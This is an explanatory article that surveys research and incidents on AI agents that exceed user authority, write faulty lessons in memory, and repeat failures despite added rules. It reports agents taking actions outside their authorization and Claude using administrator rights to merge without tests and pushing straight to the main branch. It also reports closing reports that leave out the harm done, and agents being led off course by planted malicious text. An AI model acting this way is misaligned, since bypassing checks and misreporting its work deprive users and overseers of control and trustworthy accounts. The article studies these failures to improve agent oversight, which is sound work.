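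In one case, Haiku 4.5 had explicit instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It apparently accepted the rule but was wrong about which click was final. Clearer wording of the same rule might not have helped, since the agent didn't know how the website worked. "Stop before you press any button marked Submit" would have been safer, because the agent can follow it without predicting what the next page will be.

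These cases don't conflict with Dhuri's result. Anthropic found them by searching records of its models' work for failures, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens. Dhuri's agents also faced a plain refusal, and the alternative route had a warning on it.

### How often agents exceed what the user granted

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority their users give them. It defines that authority for each task in an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the assignment. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action on the list, even if the action is harmless. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent read an online forum. The agent finds the fix but also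 uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, which the user had not authorized.

The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task puts pressure on the agent. The scope may be vague, a standing setting may conflict with the latest request, an urgent item may appear next to the ones the user mentioned, or the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure is malicious text that somebody else planted. The permitted route always works, and no software blocks the forbidden one. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total.

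Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness.

The one-in-five rate measures how often agents overstep boundaries they have to infer, not how often they break written rules. The researchers deliberately left the boundary out of everything the agent reads, so it has to infer from "suggest which emails to delete" that it should not delete any. The tasks also come from situations that had already gone wrong for somebody, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But agents may also have overstepped in ways that were not on the list, which the rate would miss.

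Even the judges sometimes disagreed about scope. A user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the AI judge did not. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when the pressure was a malicious text (17.6%). Developers train models to resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference. Agents took the forbidden action only slightly less often when it would do direct harm (17.9% of runs) than when it would not (20.8%), and that difference could be due to chance.

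The failures also tended to repeat. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the chance of at least one overstep in three runs would be

1 − 0.808^3 ≈ 47%

The actual figure was 24.3%. The overall rate for these 30 tasks may have differed somewhat from 19.2%, but the gap is large. It suggests that the oversteps were concentrated in certain combinations of agent and task, where the agent repeated its misjudgement. Users therefore can't count on a rerun to avoid the same failure.

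### Does thinking longer or asking first help?

Overall, the rate barely changed with more reasoning, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 worsened from 16.2% to 19.6%. An agent can use extra reasoning to notice a limit or to find more things to do.

Asking the user looks more promising. Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task.

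The timing of the questions makes the result look stronger. Of the 313 runs in which an agent asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping in 214. Excluding those 214 leaves 2,034 runs in which the agent asked before it had done anything wrong. It later overstepped in 99 of these, or about 5%. This figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that reaches its first question without overstepping has already got past some of the temptations.

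Asking may not be what reduces overstepping, because agents chose whether to ask, and a careful agent may both ask more and overstep less. Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%, yet they overstepped at similar overall rates, 17.9% and 19.6%. The user was also a language model that always answered and refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a busy person may approve a request without reading it.

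Agents also fail by asking too often, though this is apparently less common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counted 276 cases of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily. The true ratio could be more even, since people may be less inclined to mention a needless question than an unwanted action. The largest related category, acting outside the scope of the task, had 498 cases.

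### Poor wording or training to finish the task?

These failures may come from unclear instructions, or from training that rewards models for finishing tasks and so teaches them to treat limits as less important than results. Anthropic partly accepts both explanations. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, says the company thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries might have prevented some of its cases. The company adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic also blamed flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, because these may have taught models that finding loopholes is rewarded.

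To tell whether wording or training causes the failure, researchers would need to change one at a time. If wording is the cause, naming the missing case in the rule should stop the failure in the same model. A failure caused by training should persist despite explicit wording and disappear when the developer changes the rewards.

There is good evidence that wording matters. Codex CLI performed perfectly with a neutral file but badly with one that contained an ambiguous line. Dhuri also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which only 4.2% of choices followed the current code over an outdated rules file. Adding one sentence raised that share to 91.4%.

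But wording can't explain why agents behave differently when they read the same words. In the authorization study, the four models' average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% on identical tasks. Wording also doesn't explain why agents broke explicit bans on contributing, even when AGENTS.md quoted them. These findings suggest that something in the models contributes. They don't show that the reward for finishing is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways, and a ban on contributing also conflicts with an agent's instruction to complete its task.

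In the authorization study, agents always had a permitted way to finish the task, and they overstepped about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they did not (19.7%). These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the training explanation, that agents overstep because they can't finish otherwise. A broader version is still plausible, in which training rewards the result but never penalises unrequested extra steps, so models don't learn to avoid them.

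The most direct test of the training explanation would be to retrain a model without changing its instructions. Anthropic is now removing or repairing training environments that reward working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. If later models with the same instructions stop more often at the same obstacles, that would be strong evidence for the explanation.

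One small result from Dhuri's experiment shows how the two causes can combine. In the test with the expired credential, all five runs without a rules file and four of five with the neutral file ended with OpenCode using a more powerful credential it had found. Claude Code and Codex CLI never used it, although nobody had told them not to in those runs. The rules file for this test included a line against using credentials not given for the task. With that file, OpenCode tried the credential in one run of five, and the gate blocked the request. The line seems to have mattered only for OpenCode, though five runs per condition are too few to be sure. If the pattern is real, a successful rewording does not prove that the old wording was the only cause, since two agents behaved well without the line.

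After a failure, a developer can still test a rewording by naming the missing case in the rule and rerunning the step that went wrong, as researchers did with the reconstructed incidents. If the agent now complies, the addition is worth keeping, whatever caused the original failure. If the agent takes the same wrong step again, the rule's scope was probably not the problem, and another rewording is unlikely to fix it.

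## What does an agent carry over when a run restarts?

A correction has to be stored to outlast a session. A developer who adds a rule to a file has already worked out what went wrong, but an agent that writes its own lesson has to work that out too.

### Four steps from a mistake to a useful lesson

The agent described earlier broke the product by committing untested code. Four things have to happen for a lesson to prevent its next untested commit. The failures in this list are invented.

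1. The agent notices the mistake and writes it down. It might instead repair the code, finish the task and save nothing.
2. The note states the right cause. The agent might blame an unreliable build server when the real cause was that it skipped the tests.
3. The note is in the context when it matters. A note filed under "build server" might not turn up when the agent commits a change to the login page.
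4. The agent acts on the note. It might read the note and commit without testing anyway.

If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, the lesson would work about 41% of the time (0.8^4). A rule written by a developer who has correctly diagnosed the failure needs only the last two steps, so it would work 64% of the time.

Agents have written their own lessons since systems such as Reflexion (2023) and ExpeL (2024). Reflexion saves an agent's written reflections on its failures to guide later attempts, while ExpeL draws general rules from experience with many tasks. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* that such systems leave the model unchanged, so the harness has to find and reload each lesson every time.

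### Mistakes that leave no note

Agents sometimes get past an error without showing that they recognised it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 records of agents working in web browsers and desktop applications. The agents resolved 725 of the errors without help. In 172 of those cases, the record doesn't show the agent acknowledging the error or trying to correct it. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages long after it has the facts it needs, then finally pick the right product. As far as the record shows, the agent never detected the error, so it has nothing to write down.

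Agents can also fail to record a result they have seen. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) inspected 100 failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, which were controlling simulated robots. In 31 of the runs, the main error was a failure to record what an action had revealed, such as that a drawer was locked.

A harness can't rely on an agent's closing report for lessons either, because the report may leave out the harm. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's reports often left it out.

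### Lessons that blame the wrong cause

An agent that knows it has failed can still misjudge why. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LongPuzzleBench* with a puzzle game called Bolt Unscrew, in which screws hold boards in place. The player removes a board by moving its screws into empty holes. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up one of the few free holes, and once they are all full, the level is lost. The game gives no warning of this. Further moves have no effect, as also happens when a player clicks in the wrong place.

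The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 lost boards. In 16 of the runs, it treated the rejected moves as failed clicks and tried other targets, and it got back to a playable board in only 8. When the researchers added a statement that the board could not be completed by normal play, 23 of the 24 runs recovered. The agent was able to restart a level, but it usually failed to detect that it needed to.

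To test memory, Zhang and colleagues took 24 of the agent's failed attempts and restarted the level under three conditions. The agent kept either nothing, its full history, or a summary it had written about what went wrong and what to try next. Across all three conditions combined, none of the 72 retries completed the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt. Agents with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as agents with no memory.

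The summaries suggest why. All 24 attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that did not register. None mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and fifteen included instructions to continue the failed plan in the next attempt.

There are two reasons for caution. Many of the histories ended before the final screenshot, so the agent did not always see the lost board when it wrote the summary, although several earlier screenshots already showed the holes filled. The levels were also very hard for these models, and another 54 retries, split among three GPT-5.6 models, all failed. Because no retry succeeded under any condition, the experiment can't show whether a correct lesson would have been enough.

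The human player in the study also reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at the game. On one hard level, the player filled every hole without removing a board, changed the opening moves on the next attempt and finished on the third. GPT-6 Astra, which was allowed to write code in this test, reached a dead end without removing a board on each of its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. This comparison of one person with one run is only an anecdote, but it shows that a stronger model can eventually finish a level after repeated dead ends.

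### How a wrong lesson might recreate itself

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a wrong lesson can return after it is deleted, which they call error reproduction. The lesson shapes what the agent does, the harness saves a record of those actions, and the agent later draws the same wrong lesson from the record.

Suppose an agent's note says that the test server is unreliable and that the agent should skip the tests if they time out. The tests time out on its next ten commits, so it skips them, and by luck nothing breaks. A developer then deletes the note, but the saved sessions from those commits remain. When the agent next looks through them for lessons, it finds ten commits that went through without tests and writes a new note saying that the tests are optional.

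The evidence for this loop is correlational. The researchers traced each stored lesson back to any earlier lessons in the agent's context when it produced the records the lesson was drawn from. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on the other test tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points.

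Hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if no error passes from one lesson to the next. If an agent retrieves a family of related lessons mainly on difficult tasks, it will do badly when it uses them, and the whole family will be flagged even if every lesson in it is correct. Wang and colleagues also do not have the number of lessons behind each rate, and they state that the analysis cannot establish a cause. The loop is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it by removing a wrong lesson and watching it return.

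A small experiment tested how much a wrong lesson matters on the very next task. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons, one correct and one faulty, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps. It succeeded on 40% with the correct lessons, 23% with no lessons and 20% with the faulty ones. With only 30 tasks, the correct lessons led to five more successes than no lessons, and the faulty ones to about one fewer, so most of the gap between correct and faulty lessons in this test came from the benefit of the correct ones.

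### Does memory help on balance?

Usually it does. Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of memory with an agent that had none, using three open-weight models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks while updating its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not practised. The table shows the final results, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type.

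| Memory | What it keeps | Average success | Settings where it did worse than no memory |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: |
| None | Nothing | 40.6% | – |
| ExpeL | Rules drawn from many tasks | 45.0% | 3 of 9 |
| AutoRefine | Skills, with regular removal of the weakest | 46.7% | 1 of 9 |
| Lessons only | Rules, summaries and strategies | 49.0% | 0 of 9 |
| Records and lessons | Both | 49.3% | 1 of 9 |
| Reflexion | Written reflections | 52.9% | 0 of 9 |
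| Records only | What the agent did and how it turned out | 53.5% | 0 of 9 |
| Anti-Persistence | Records, plus advice it deletes after each task | 59.9% | 0 of 9 |

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, agents with memory beat agents without it in 58 of the 63 comparisons, so the title is a poor summary of the paper's main results. But the exceptions can be severe. On household chores, the memory system ExpeL cut the success rate of Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models, from 29.3% to 7.2%, while it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. A developer can't assume that a memory system that works with one model will work with another.

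Plain records did better than lessons in seven of the nine settings, and adding lessons to the records lowered the average. This fits the puzzle evidence that agents are poor at stating causes, because a record of what happened contains no diagnosis that could be wrong. The record can still contain bad actions, which a later agent may copy.

Anti-Persistence, the researchers' own method, keeps the records, writes fresh advice for each new task and then discards the advice. To test whether discarding it mattered, they ran a version that stored the advice for later tasks. That version had lower success in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 points. Error reproduction could explain the drop, but advice written for one task may also be a poor fit for the next, even if it was correct at the time.

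### Finding the right note and using it

A memory soon becomes too large to load in full. Kansal and colleagues found that the records and reflections from failures on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, would have filled their model's context window more than ten times over. The harness therefore has to choose which notes to load. Harnesses commonly convert each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then load the notes from the tasks whose numbers are closest to the new task's.

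This works well when similar tasks lead to similar mistakes, but a mistake can also recur in a task that looks different. The descriptions of a documentation change and a payment system change have little in common, yet both tasks end with a commit, which is where the lesson about running the tests applies. A short rules file avoids this problem because the harness loads all of it every time.

Loading more notes can lower an agent's success rate. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% of household chores when its memory supplied up to five past records, compared with 86.0% with one record and 91.3% with ten. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the text of its whole history, then added as many old images as would fit. With the images added, its average success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and the input grew almost fivefold.

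An agent may not use the right information even when that information is in its context. Liang and colleagues examined 400 failures in which GPT-5.4-mini had the full text of the history in its context. In 61.3% of them, the failure began when the agent acted on a belief that the history contradicted, such as by looking for a book in a place where the book no longer was. Retrieval can't have been the problem in most of these cases, though some details may have been visible only in older images that the agent no longer had.

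In the puzzle study, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card stating the rules of each game. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. An agent can know that a screw needs an empty hole and still fail to foresee, three moves ahead, that there won't be one. A lesson that states a fact leaves the agent to work out what to do about it, so "run npm test before committing" is a better lesson than "untested commits can break the product".

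### Measuring how often errors recur

Most memory tests report only whether the agent finished its task. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* also reports an error recurrence rate, which measures how often an agent repeats an error that its history should have taught it to avoid. In each episode, the agent receives a history of earlier events in a simulated home and then has to carry out a new task there. For N episodes, the rate is

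ERR = (1/N) × Σ min(1, E / max(1, K))

where E is the number of distinct errors the agent repeats in an episode and K is the number of decisions in it that depend on the history. Suppose an agent repeats one known error in an episode with four such decisions, repeats two in an episode with two, and repeats none in a third episode. The scores are 0.25, 1 and 0, so its rate is about 42%.

The measure is broader than recurrence in the usual sense because it counts an agent that looks for something in its old location, even if nobody made a mistake earlier. Two of the benchmark's four task types are closer to the problem of repeated mistakes. In one, the history includes a failed action, such as an attempt to open a locked drawer. In the other, it includes several corrections that follow a pattern, such as moving a knife and then a spoon from the table to a drawer, and the agent has to apply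 the pattern to a fork.

The next table compares five memory systems with keeping the full text of the history in context, all on GPT-5.4-mini. Lower recurrence is better.

| Memory system | Average success | Average recurrence | Recurrence after a failed action | Recurrence after corrections |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Full text history | 35.3% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 41.9% |
| MIRIX | 28.2% | 46.7% | 20.5% | 48.8% |
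| MemVerse | 28.9% | 45.1% | 24.0% | 46.8% |
| MMA | 23.4% | 47.2% | 22.8% | 51.2% |
| TeleMem | 37.8% | 35.7% | 37.3% | 58.1% |
| EMem | 58.9% | 24.3% | 17.1% | 27.1% |

Three of the five memory systems made agents repeat errors more often on average. TeleMem improved the average only because it was very good at tracking objects that had moved. After a failed action, its agent repeated the error more than twice as often as an agent with the plain history. EMem, which Liang and colleagues designed, did best overall but hardly changed recurrence after failed actions. The comparison is demanding because the agent without a memory system has the full history. In long-term use, that history would not fit in the context, and the agent would have much less information.

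A low recurrence rate means little without the success rate. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, repeated errors after failed actions at a rate of 10.3%, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. But it completed only 5.3% of those tasks, while Gemini completed 60.5%. An agent can avoid repeating an error with a locked drawer by failing before it reaches the drawer.

### Storing the lesson in the weights

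A different approach is to train the lesson into the model. An agent has to find, load and apply written text each time, and that text competes with everything else in the context. Changing the weights alters what the model tends to do, so the agent doesn't need a note. But retraining a whole model is expensive and can damage abilities it already has.

Kansal and colleagues propose a method called Self-Direction that needs less computation. After a failure, the agent reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of how to respond better. The system uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it can attach to the model or remove. For Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study, training an adapter takes about a minute and a half on a data-centre chip and changes none of the original weights. The system keeps the adapters in a library and attaches the one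 whose original task is most similar to the current task.

On GAIA, success rose from 38.8% on the first attempt to 55.8% with the full procedure, 10.3 points higher than when the agent read its reflections as text. Some of the rise comes from having more attempts. An agent with no lessons solved about 50% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, so the lessons added about 6 points over retrying alone.

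The most direct test of repeated mistakes used 185 tasks from three benchmarks that the agent had already failed. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time.

| Method | Solved on the first return | Solved on the first two | Solved on all three |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Retrying without a lesson | 42 (22.7%) | 22 (11.9%) | 18 (9.7%) |
| Self-Direction | 52 (28.1%) | 40 (21.6%) | 35 (18.9%) |

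The main benefit of Self-Direction was that its fixes lasted, though it did not fix many more failures on the first return. About two thirds of the tasks it solved on the first return stayed solved, compared with 43% for plain retrying. Even so, it consistently avoided only 35 of the 185 earlier mistakes. The gain varied between benchmarks. On GAIA, the number of tasks solved on all three returns rose from 7 to 20 out of 101, but on a set of command-line tasks it rose only from 6 to 7 out of 44.

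The tasks were the same each time, which is an easier test than recognising an old mistake in a new setting. Some evidence suggests that the lessons transfer. Adapters trained on the easier GAIA tasks raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without a lesson reached 43%.

The system tries every task without an adapter first and attaches one only after a failure, which limits its use against incidents in which agents delete data. This order protects the model's existing abilities, and it is reasonable for a research question or a failed test, where the agent can easily try again. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent deleted it on the first attempt.

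### Why agents recover better within a run

Agents seem much more capable of learning when they meet the same kind of error twice in one run. Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

The 76.0% is not comparable to Self-Direction's 18.9% because it covers only cases in which the agent repeated its mistake. It measures how well agents repair a repeated error, not how often they avoid one, so an agent that typed into the wrong field ten times and noticed each time would have a perfect score.

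The figure also doesn't prove that the earlier recovery helped. Some errors are easy to fix, and an agent that recovers from one the first time will probably do so again whether or not it has learned anything. The counting method may also exaggerate the pattern, because the researchers paired each recovered error with every later error in the run. A single run with five errors of the same type, all recovered, therefore contributes ten pairs.

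Still, there is good reason to expect agents to do better within a run, because the error, the correction and its result are all in the context, in full and in order. The agent can use them without a diagnosis or a search. Compaction can remove these details partway through a run, and the end of the session removes them altogether. The next session gets at most a short note, written by an agent that may have fixed the problem without understanding it. An agent that corrects itself quickly in one session may therefore repeat the mistake in the next, even though a user could reasonably expect it to do better.

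### The case for written lessons

Written memory remains useful despite these failures. It beat no memory in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues, and it is the only option for the many people who can't change their model's weights. Kansal and colleagues, whose method competes with written memory, acknowledge that text works with any family of models and that people can read it. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so a company that switches models has to train a new adapter.

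Checking lessons before storing them can help, but approved lessons can still hurt the performance of an agent that was doing well without them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson and kept only those it approved, an agent's success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues permanently added approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

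Stating the cause of a mistake is the agent's weakest step, but a person can easily correct it. A developer who opens the memory file and finds a note that wrongly attributes a failure to the build server can write in the real cause before the agent uses the note again. Nobody can find that error by reading an adapter, because an adapter stores what was learned as numerical weights.

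## Why do failures come back after a rule is added for each one?

Correcting an agent's note helps only if the corrected note covers the next failure. People who run an agent for months often fall into a cycle. The agent fails and apologises, someone writes a rule, and the agent works well for a while. Then a related failure appears, and someone adds another rule.

Failures can keep coming back even if the agent never breaks a rule. Some later failures repeat the one that the earlier rule was meant to prevent. Others fall just outside the rule or have a cause it didn't address. A single incident rarely shows which kind of failure it is, but a few people have described a whole series of incidents.

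### One bug, four times

Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, a live-music app, with Claude, which has a persistent memory. His *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026) traces a bug that kept returning in the app in March 2026. The app was supposed to mark a concert as live at its start time. A background program checked the schedule every minute, but it expected a date such as 2026-03-21, and the database software supplied 2026-03-21T00:00:00Z. Each check failed and logged an error, and the program kept running. The test plan included a trial on the live system, but nobody had done it.

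| Stage | What went wrong | Response |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| First concert | The app didn't go live, because the code could not read the date | Three emergency fixes in 30 minutes, straight into the main version |
| Next day | A new feature copied the original date handling, and the same change undid the emergency fix | Another fix eight minutes later, and a rule to "verify runtime behavior, not just code correctness" |
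| A few days later | One function still contained a leftover from the emergency fix, so no concert had gone live for two days | A further fix, with four tests that use a real database |
| A few days after that | Tapping an album in the search results did nothing | A one-word fix, which Claude merged without waiting for the tests |

Meiklejohn counts the leftover as the date bug's fourth appearance, since the second stage broke two functions. But it is weak evidence that Claude ignored the new rule, because by Meiklejohn's account the incomplete fix came before the rule, so the faulty code was already in the product. A new rule affects the agent's later work, and somebody still has to check the earlier work. The four tests did this for the date bug by putting a concert into a database, running the program and checking that the concert's status changed.

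Claude used administrator rights to bypass the automatic tests and merge its fix for the search bug. When Meiklejohn asked about the first emergency, Claude did not remember it because it had not saved a note afterward. The cause was a missing lesson, as described in the previous section, rather than the failure of a stored rule.

Soon afterwards, in the same session, Claude pushed another change directly to the main version, without a branch or a review. This time a correction was in its context, but it was about merging without tests, and a direct push is a different way to bypass the same checks. Claude apologised again, and its memory now has one note against administrator merges and another against direct pushes. Each note describes only the incident that led to it, so neither would cover other ways to bypass the checks, such as switching off a failing test.

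The notes also did not remove the causes. Claude could still merge with administrator rights. The app's tests for this feature checked the server's replies but never tapped a button as a user would.

Meiklejohn's rules file had grown to more than 500 lines by then, and Meiklejohn complains in the post that Claude ignores the rules and that it finds gaps between them. The examples mostly support the second complaint. A rule against database triggers followed trouble with migrations, and a rule to change strategy after two failed attempts followed eleven attempts at the same fix, but the post describes no clear case of Claude breaking either rule later. Meiklejohn also describes an agent that saves a note against pushing to the main version and then pushes to it in the same session. That would be a true recurrence, but in the step-by-step account the push comes before the note.

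### A shop that went back to discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in 2025, the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Its system prompt told it to make a profit.

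The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave away goods from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

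Anthropic does not report whether Claudius had saved the plan in its notes. If it had not, the plan may have been missing from its context when the next customer asked. But Anthropic also suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, a tendency that no note would remove. If so, that tendency could explain why Claudius promised to end discounts and then offered them again, since both times it agreed with the person it was talking to.

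Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also added an agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive. Seymour Cash's rules for Claudius included a minimum margin of 50%, and it had to approve every financial decision.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item. The pressure against discounts had partly shifted the generosity to refunds and credits. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

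Anthropic judged that a procedure was more useful. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. The inventory system also showed what each item had cost. Quoted prices and waiting times increased but were more realistic, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared over the second phase.

The shop's results don't show that written instructions are useless, because the procedure was itself one. It specified when to act and what to do, and the tools supplied the information Claudius had previously guessed. Better prompts also helped with the discounts. How much each change contributed is unknown, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, and many customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

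Claudius remained easy to persuade where no written rule applied. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. By the definition used so far, these are new mistakes, because no rule about discounts was meant to cover onions or wages, but to someone running the shop they would probably feel like the old mistake of being too easily persuaded.

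### How often does a failure resemble an earlier one?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, measured how common such families of failures are in a run of 500 financial reasoning tasks from the Formula benchmark. They are building a tutor for Vietnamese students. The tutor learns by keeping a playbook, a list of lessons that it reads with each new task. After a task, a model diagnoses what went wrong, and the system can add a lesson.

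The agent failed 142 of the 500 tasks. Of those failures, 115 (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure, even though the system had been adapting in between.

To decide whether two failures were alike, the researchers joined the description of each error to the diagnosis of its cause and had a language model called BGE-M3 convert the text to numbers, as harnesses do when they search for notes. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers, or vectors, u and v:

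similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. A pair counted as related if it scored above 0.8.

The 81.0% is less striking than it sounds, because an early failure has more than a hundred later ones to match. Suppose that any two of the 142 failures had the same chance p of passing the threshold, independently of the other pairs. The expected share with at least one later match would be

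1 − [1 − (1 − p)^142] / (142p)

This reaches 81% when p is only about 3.7%. A small amount of chance resemblance could therefore produce the headline figure.

It explains the other results less well. With p at 3.7%, about 19% of the failures would have five or more later matches and almost none would have twenty, but the actual shares were 51.4% and 12.0%. The failures seem to form clusters, some of them large, as one would expect if a few weaknesses caused most of them.

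Part of the clustering may still come from the wording of the diagnoses. All the tasks concern finance, and a model wrote the diagnoses, so two different errors could look alike if the model described both as a misread formula. A stricter threshold would also find fewer matches.

The larger gap is that the count has no comparison run without lessons, so nobody knows how many more than 142 failures there would have been otherwise. If a lesson halved the failures in a cluster of 20, the remaining ten would still resemble each other, and nine of them would count as having a later match. The result is good evidence that writing a lesson after each failure did not eliminate whole groups of similar failures, but it doesn't show that the lessons had no effect.

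### Rules that have gone out of date

A rule can also cause failures if it isn't updated when the project changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file specified Python's print command for progress messages, while the code used Python's logging system. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention. For each kind, the researchers also swapped the file's convention with the code's, so that an agent's own preferences could not decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project, twice per condition.

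The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

These agents followed their rules more closely than agents in most of the adherence studies. The harness loads the same line from the rules file each time, so the mistake would return in every session, for every developer on the project. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' obedience to training. The model receives the rules file as an instruction but the code as tool output, and model developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that text planted in a web page cannot redirect the model.

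Files that nobody revises are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Dos Santos and colleagues examined 100 popular projects and found 24 with a file that had never been revised, although development had continued in all 24 and two had added more than 1,500 commits. An unrevised file may still be correct. References to code that no longer exists are a more direct sign that a file is out of date, and a checker flagged them in 23.0% of 356 public repositories. For 24 days, the rules file in OpenAI's repository for Codex CLI contained an instruction to update a document that somebody had deleted.

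Xu and Wu tested a remedy that does not require anyone to find the outdated line. They added a sentence to the user's personal rules file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each conflict. Most choices then matched the code. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence, and the tests passed in every run.

The sentence telling agents to prefer the code could do harm after a repair, though. A rule written after a failure often contradicts the existing code, because that code is what failed. If Meiklejohn had written a rule about the correct way to read dates while half of the app still read them the old way, an agent following that sentence might have copied the bug. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source, so their result doesn't apply to this case. They do distinguish a description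 of the code, such as "we use print for progress messages", from a rule such as "run the tests before you commit". An agent can check the description against the project, but it shouldn't drop the rule just because past commits went untested.

Rules can also go out of date when the model changes. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers moving to that model to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because it already writes more briefly than earlier models. A rule added to shorten the old model's answers could make the new model's answers too short.

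### Rules that pile up

Rule files tend to grow because adding a rule takes a minute, while removing one requires judging whether the failure it was written to prevent could still happen. The number of possible conflicts between pairs of rules grows faster than the number of rules. A file with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 rules make 45 pairs and 40 rules make 780.

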